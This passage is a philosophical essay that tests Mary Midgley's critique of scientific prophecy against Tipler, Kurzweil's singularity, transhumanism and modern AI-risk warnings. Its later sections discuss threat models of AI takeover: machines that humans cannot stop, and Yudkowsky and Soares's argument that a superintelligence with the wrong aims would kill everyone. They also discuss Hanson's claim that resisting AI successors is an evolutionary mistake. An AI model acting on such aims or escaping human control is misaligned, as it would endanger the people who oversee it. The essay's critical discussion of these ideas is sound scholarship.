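Midgley argues that anyone who proposes to remake living things must first explain how to get round the physical obstacles. For a biologist who wants to engineer flying pigs, the obstacle is the mammalian skeleton, which rules them out. The editorial quotes her applying this rule to Dyson's offer to adapt people for outdoor life on Mars.

The rule is fair, and Dyson partly followed it in his 1979 paper. He identified the problem of waste heat himself and called the result a "sad conclusion" before proposing hibernation. He had much less to offer on biology. He asked whether anything could do the work of muscle, nerve or brain at very low temperatures, and wrote, "I have no answers to these questions."

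Midgley also traces the dreams partly to what the editorial calls "a reckless appetite for power", and quotes Bernal's remark that the stars cannot be allowed to carry on in their old way. In a passage Gustafson reproduces, she says the dreamers treat the biosphere as waste matter and the human body as "a rather unsatisfactory ship in which the intellect has to sail". She calls the idea that we can despise our earthly life "disastrous" because it distorts people's view of what a human being is here and now.

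Her description fits some of these writers well. Bernal asked what it would take to "abandon the world and subdue the flesh". Moravec called people "uncomfortable halfbreeds", part biology and part culture, and the New Atlantis essay quotes him resenting bodily drives he could never fully satisfy. Her description fits Dyson's paper poorly, since he hoped his cold creatures might have some equivalent of hands, voices and eyes.

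People who want power can still be right about what physics permits, so Midgley's diagnosis does not refute the plans. She feared that the dreams would distract people from rescuing their own planet. She may be right, but she asserts this effect without showing it. Bernal, at least, thought that once most people lived in space, much of the Earth could return to nature.

### Candour and the "last chapter"

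Midgley rejected the excuse that nobody takes last chapters seriously, but Gustafson thinks Dyson deserves more credit for candour than she gives him. In *Infinite in All Directions* (1988), Dyson writes that in looking to the future "we give up immediately any pretext of being scientifically respectable".

Dyson had been less modest in his 1979 paper in *Reviews of Modern Physics*, which he wanted to help make the study of the end of the universe "a respectable scientific discipline and not merely a branch of theology". He complained that earlier authors wrote about the subject in an apologetic or joking style, and that Weinberg had given the whole future only five pages at the end of a book. Gustafson's defence therefore suits the 1988 book better than the paper. A better defence of the paper is that Dyson never used the last-chapter excuse. He put his philosophy in the first lecture, admitted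 that his answers might only reflect his optimism, and followed it with equations that others could check.

Oppy points out that Tipler's *The Physics of Immortality* opens by telling bereaved readers that, according to modern physics, they and their dead "shall live again". About three hundred pages later, Tipler writes that he does not yet believe in the Omega Point. Many readers may miss this admission because, as Oppy remarks, many get only part of the way through a book.

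Bernal was more candid than either. He began by distinguishing "the future of desire and the future of fate", which he said human reason had never learnt to separate. He wrote that as science replaces religion, the soul's paradise gives way to a Utopian future for the species. This is close to Midgley's own diagnosis, though Bernal wrote it when she was about ten.

### Were her targets marginal?

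Midgley agreed that most scientists do not write this sort of thing and that many deplore it. But the writers she quoted were respected in their profession, and some were very distinguished. Learned reviewers might scorn the ideas, she said, but journalists and science fiction writers pass them on. She thought the reply that nobody really believes them was "a bit naive about the way belief works", because readers absorb a picture of the world rather than a set of propositions.

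The sales of Tipler's later book support Midgley's point about the audience for such ideas. Oppy reports that *The Physics of Immortality* spent many weeks near the top of the bestseller lists, although the cosmologist George Ellis had called it "a masterpiece of pseudoscience" in *Nature*. It is harder to say how much such books change anyone's outlook. Gustafson thought their effects filter through popular culture, but that their authors were not household names even among theologians.

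### Oppy's test of the Omega Point

Oppy knew Midgley's lectures and thought them interesting, but he had a different aim. He took Tipler to be serious, listed the assumptions the theory needs, and asked whether there was any reason to believe them.

Tipler's theory requires the universe to end in a single point, but when Oppy wrote, around 1999, the evidence favoured endless expansion. Life must fill the universe and survive until the end, though the final heat would tear protons apart. Future machines must choose to recreate the dead, and Oppy could not see why their owners would bother, or where the information would come from. All information must reach the final point, but some of it will probably fall into black holes. Oppy had no objection in principle to superintelligent machines, though he thought it unlikely that they would succeed us. He concluded that the theory was "utterly implausible"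 at best.

These arguments don't depend on a view about religion or Tipler's motives, so they could persuade a reader who found Midgley's diagnosis unfair. Oppy comes close to that diagnosis only in his footnotes. Tipler had claimed that his theory was beautiful, and Oppy suspected that its main beauty was its promise to fulfil common human desires. Tipler had also said that he made no appeal to faith, but Oppy answered that here "there is not much difference between hope and faith".

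## Does her critique apply to transhumanism and to warnings about AI?

Midgley answered part of this question herself in *What Is Philosophy for?* (2018), published a few weeks before she died at 99. She criticised both people who hope for a singularity and people who fear one, meaning a predicted point at which machine intelligence surpasses human intelligence and abruptly changes history. Prospect's *Looking at the world as a whole* (2018), based on an interview with her in those weeks, includes "theorists who insist we must look to machines for our salvation" among her targets.

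Goodreads reviewers of the book give fairly consistent accounts of her reasons. Kevin Crowe reports that she tied intelligence to consciousness. In her view, an intelligent creature learns from what it has done, emotionally as well as intellectually, which she thought animals could do and machines made of circuits could not. Humphrey J. quotes her description of reasoning as "a vast range of activities", from pondering and brooding to doubting and proposing, and says she saw the singularity as a manic, less soulful version of Christian eschatology. According to Todd, she did not object to computer takeovers in science fiction, but she did object when clever people believed in them, because they then stopped facing the problems they actually had.

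Midgley may be right about the word "intelligence", but people who worry about AI could make their case without it. A machine that can plan and carry out a cyberattack does the same damage whether or not it feels anything. Her closing argument has a similar gap. According to a reader who quotes the Portuguese edition, she ends the book by claiming that even the most admirable machines can't make better choices than the people who program them. Chess programs have chosen better moves than their programmers for decades, though her older point about makers and their ideals still holds for decisions about what is worth having.

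Midgley held that machines derive from living things and make no sense apart from them. Humphrey J. also objects that, if this is true, a person working with a machine may already have the enhanced intelligence that she dismissed as a fable.

She still thought AI could be dangerous. According to Crowe, she believed people would put themselves at great risk if they tried to replace conscious animals with machines. She seems to have been worried about machines with too little judgement, rather than machines too clever to control.

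### The singularity as an apocalypse

Scholars of religion found much the same pattern, apparently independently of Midgley. *A Better Life Through Information Technology?* (DeLashmutt, 2006) examines Moravec, Tipler and Ray Kurzweil, the American inventor who popularised the singularity. DeLashmutt, a theologian, calls their work "techno-theology" because they look to machines to fulfil theological hopes, such as an end to death and a destiny for the universe. All three treat a person as a pattern that another material could carry. Tipler defines a person as a computer program that can pass the Turing test, in which a machine tries to seem human in conversation.

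Kurzweil fits Midgley's description best. At a 2001 panel discussion in Washington National Cathedral, he said that "the purpose of life—and of our lives—is to evolve". Here he states the escalator model outright as a creed. DeLashmutt also finds him arguing, in effect, that technology must be able to overcome death because people need to overcome it, an inference that breaks Midgley's rule about predictions and ideals.

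DeLashmutt doesn't list Midgley among his references, and he proposes a different remedy. He objects that life extension only postpones death, whereas Christianity promises victory over it. This gives Christians a reason to prefer Christianity's promise, but Midgley could not have used the argument, since she told Prospect that when she tried to pray, "Nothing came back."

The religious studies professor Robert Geraci calls the movement "Apocalyptic AI". Geraci and Robinson (2019), in *Introduction to the Symposium on Artificial Intelligence and Apocalypticism*, summarise his account. Believers divide the world into mind and body, and put machines on the side of mind. They feel alienated because brains learn slowly and bodies die. They look forward to a glorious new world of computation, which Moravec called the "Mind Fire" and which they expect to enter by uploading themselves. Geraci took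 this structure from Jewish and Christian apocalypses such as 2 Baruch and Revelation, and from scholarship on them. He also finds a counterpart to the thousand-year reign of Jesus that precedes the New Jerusalem, since technology is supposed to make a paradise on Earth before it does away with biological life. The summary doesn't mention Midgley, so he too probably reached his view independently of her.

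Several people have found this pattern separately, so it is probably there, though they describe it somewhat differently. Midgley describes an escalator that climbs steadily, while others describe an apocalypse that divides history into before and after. Kurzweil's account has both, because he draws a smooth curve through the whole history of life and ends it with a rupture in 2045.

### Kurzweil's curve

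In *Machines of Loving Grace*, a chapter of *More Everything Forever*, the science writer Adam Becker (2025) traces Kurzweil's interest in all this to the death of his father in 1970. Kurzweil has kept fifty boxes of his father's letters, music and bills. He expects an AI to combine them with DNA from his father's grave and his own memories to make a program he can talk to.

Kurzweil bases his main argument on a "law of accelerating returns". He says technology builds on itself, as evolution does, so each advance brings the next one sooner. He lists milestones from the first cells to the computer, finds that the gaps between them shrink, and concludes that the singularity is inevitable.

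This is William Day's argument for Omega Man with more data points, and it has the same weakness. As Becker notes, Kurzweil mostly chose biological milestones that lead to us, and his technological ones leave out gunpowder, Newtonian physics and the germ theory of disease. Becker doubts that Kurzweil did this on purpose. People know the recent past in detail and the distant past only in outline, so a list of memorable events will cluster near the present. Kurzweil says he found the same trend in lists from fifteen sources, but all fifteen would share the bias if it comes from living at this point in history.

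Becker also completes an example used by Midgley's opponents, who reminded doubters that nobody had once believed people could travel faster than twenty miles an hour. Trains matched horses by 1830, and cars, aircraft and rockets kept raising the speed record until 26 May 1969, when the crew of Apollo 10 returned from the Moon at 24,816 miles an hour. Nobody had gone faster when Becker wrote, more than fifty years later. He thinks every exponential trend eventually ends. In 1960 researchers at the University of Illinois extended the growth curve of the world's population and jokingly announced that it would reach infinity on 13 November 2026. That date has passed, and the population is about eight billion.

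Becker's moral objection is close to Midgley's complaint about treating the biosphere as waste matter. Kurzweil wants intelligence to spread through the universe and turn its matter into computers, until "the universe wakes up". Becker calls this a euphemism for total destruction. Kurzweil says 0.01% of the universe's matter and energy would be enough, but Becker finds this restraint hard to believe after Kurzweil has talked so much about saturating everything.

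So Midgley's critique applies to Kurzweil with very little change. Machines could still pass human level, though, because a trend can go a long way before it ends. Becker cites a 2022 study which found that exponential increases in computing power brought only linear gains at chess, Go and weather forecasting. Those linear gains were enough to take chess programs past every human player. The philosopher Chalmers (2010) argues that human thinking is probably far from the limits of what is physically possible, so there should be plenty of room for better thinking.

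In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good gave an argument for superhuman machines that doesn't mention evolution. He pointed out that designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine that surpassed people at every intellectual activity could design better machines than people can, and those could design better ones still. In 1987 Midgley said that forecasts of superhumans had "no standing at all" because they rested on the escalator model and were "not separately argued for", but Good and Chalmers do argue for superhuman machines separately.

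Their argument could still fail if each improvement is much harder to find than the last. Becker has some evidence of this, since by 2014 it took about eighteen times as much research effort as in 1971 to keep doubling the number of transistors on a chip. His doubts about AI itself now look weaker. He quoted a 2024 warning from the roboticist Rodney Brooks that an "AI winter", a long lull in progress, might come soon. None had come by the end of 2026, the year a model disproved Erdős's conjecture.

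### Transhumanism without destiny

Many transhumanists hold that technology can and should greatly improve the human condition, a view that doesn't depend on Kurzweil's curve. Some of them do talk as Midgley would expect. Max More, a founder of the Extropian movement of the 1980s and 1990s, said in 1994 that he saw a "need for transcendence deeply built into humanity". Midgley largely agreed, but she regarded scientific prophecy as an "illicit satisfaction" of spiritual needs that people were ignoring. The World Transhumanist Association, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom helped to found in 1998, was more cautious. It called for forums "where people can rationally debate what needs to be done", which treats the future as a choice, as Midgley wanted.

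In *The penalty of Adams*, the astronomer Milan Ćirković (2026) defends transhumanism on still broader terms. He defines it as any thought or action which assumes that the human condition isn't fixed and that people can improve it by solving problems rationally. This definition is broad enough to include spectacles and vaccines, so Midgley could have accepted nearly all of it, but it gives no particular support to uploading.

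Ćirković is replying to Becker and to the critic Adam Kirsch, who grouped transhumanists with environmentalists who would like humanity to disappear. Against Kirsch, he argues that new forms of life need not displace old ones. Bacteria flourished after more complex cells appeared, and birds diversified alongside mammals. This is close to Midgley's picture of evolution as a bush, on which a new branch can grow without the others dying. But his examples show only that new forms can arise without the old ones going extinct. Many species have died out when a stronger competitor arrived, and someone who fears AI needs to show only that this might happen to us.

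Against Becker, Ćirković argues that "no future whatsoever" is possible unless people manage existential risks. This is hard to dispute, but it doesn't establish which risks are real. Becker is also concerned about such risks. In *Technological Salvation?*, the theologian Ted Peters (2025) quotes him on global warming and nuclear war, which Becker regards as social problems that call for social solutions. Becker rejects the hope that a well-behaved superintelligence would solve them all.

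Ćirković also accuses Becker of contradicting himself by calling superintelligence impossible while demanding regulation to prevent it. In *Machines of Loving Grace*, at least, Becker only calls Kurzweil's claims "excessively confident" and allows that human-level AI may be possible in theory but prohibitively difficult in practice. A person can consistently believe that and want some regulation. Ćirković's own position has a problem, because he makes managing existential risk the foundation of any future but dismisses much of the fear of AI as "doomsterism", largely on the basis of the bacteria and the birds.

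### Are AIs our descendants?

The economist Robin Hanson gives Ćirković further support in his 2023 article "AIs Will Be Our Mind Children", whose title echoes that of Moravec's book. Hanson says that human-level AIs will be "literally our descendants", rather than competing aliens. He therefore argues that anyone who instinctively wants to fight them because they are strange is making "a huge evolutionary mistake", since natural selection "does not approve" of favouring one's own generation over later ones.

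This is doubtful as biology. Natural selection favours traits that help the genes behind them spread, and an AI carries none of its makers' genes. Hanson could widen "descendant" to include anything that inherits our ideas, and an AI trained on human writing might then qualify. But natural selection isn't a standard of right and wrong. A priest's vow of celibacy is also an evolutionary mistake in Hanson's sense, and this is no argument against the vow.

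So Hanson does seem to turn a prediction into an ideal. He starts by predicting which instincts will tend to spread and ends by advising people which instincts to trust. He makes a better argument when he says that strangeness alone is a poor reason to reject one's successors, because our great-grandchildren will probably be strange too. People can discuss that as a question of value without appealing to natural selection, but they still wouldn't know how these successors would treat their ancestors.

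### Does it matter if a warning sounds like Revelation?

In 1965, Good wrote that the survival of humanity depended on building an ultraintelligent machine soon. *The human era is ending* (Gray, 2023) reports that by 1998 he wanted to change "survival" to "extinction", because he thought international competition would keep people from stopping the machines. He had moved from a salvation narrative to an apocalyptic one, but he still expected the machines to surpass us.

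Gray, a philosopher, hears echoes of religion both in Kurzweil's hopes and in *Our Final Invention*, a book by James Barrat that shares the fears Good had later in life. Although Gray is tempted to treat them as rival apocalyptic myths, he doesn't dismiss Barrat's fears this way, because he thinks Barrat is "rigorously empirical" about his reasons, which include the fact that the designers of ChatGPT don't understand how its abilities developed. Gray is less careful when he dismisses the idea that evolution tends towards a single godlike intelligence as "a relic of monotheism". The idea may well have come from monotheism, but its origin doesn't show that it is false. Midgley gives the better objection, that natural selection has no such tendency.

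A resemblance to religion does matter when people have only a forecaster's word to go on. If a forecast offers its believers something they badly want, such as a conversation with a dead father, their confidence is weaker evidence that it is true. In *AI vs IQ*, Cave, who describes himself as a former sceptic about the singularity, says his scepticism stemmed largely from the "quasi-religious awe" around it. People have also wrongly predicted the end of the world many times. Geraci and Robinson tell of Ruth Kline, the last member of an English sect, who died in 2012 after a lifetime of waiting for Jesus to return and live with her in Bedford. This history is a fair reason to ask for good evidence, but it doesn't show that the next warning lacks it.

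Becker recalls reading an alarming forecast in early 2020, when the United States had only a handful of known covid cases. A tweet predicted hundreds of thousands by the end of March. This seemed so unlikely to him that he looked for a mistake, but he couldn't find one, and several weeks later the prediction proved right. The epidemic's growth was bound to end, as Becker says all exponential growth is, but it did enormous damage first.

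A warning can also contain myth that it doesn't need. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of modern AI, left Google in 2023 to warn about the technology, and said that humanity might be "just a passing phase in the evolution of intelligence", which repeats the escalator picture. His warning didn't need that picture, because he could have said only that machines might become more capable than people and hard to control. The computer scientist Bishop makes this kind of separation in *The Singularity, or How I Learned to Stop Worrying and Love AI*, where he rejects worry about the singularity but accepts that widespread use of autonomous machines poses an existential danger.

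### What a warning has to show

Kurzweil's promise that people alive at the singularity will live as long as they like needs evidence that the technology will work and some reason to think such a life would be good. Someone who says that machines will inevitably succeed us has to show that nobody can stop them. A warning needs less proof, because a danger can be worth preventing even if it is far from certain.

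Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares claim more than they need to in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They argue that engineers can't choose exactly what aims an AI system will acquire in training, and that a superintelligent machine with the wrong aims would kill everyone. This fits only part of Geraci's pattern, since no perfected world follows and nobody gets a better body. Yudkowsky and Soares also don't welcome the outcome or think people have a duty to produce the inevitable. Their prediction is conditional, and they want governments to prevent anyone from building the machine.

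Their book uses evolution as an example of a process that selected for leaving offspring but produced creatures that want other things, such as sweet food with no calories. They think training an AI could go wrong in a similar way. Ćirković cites the book when he complains that many people hear "the next step in evolution" and think of extermination, but they don't reason that way.

This clears them of Midgley's charge that prophets mix up predictions and ideals, but doesn't make them right. Nobody has a superintelligent machine to inspect, so they have to extrapolate from weaker ones, and "everyone dies" is a very confident conclusion to draw from that. They are still better placed than Day was in 1979, because the weaker machines exist and other people can test whether the machines behave as predicted.
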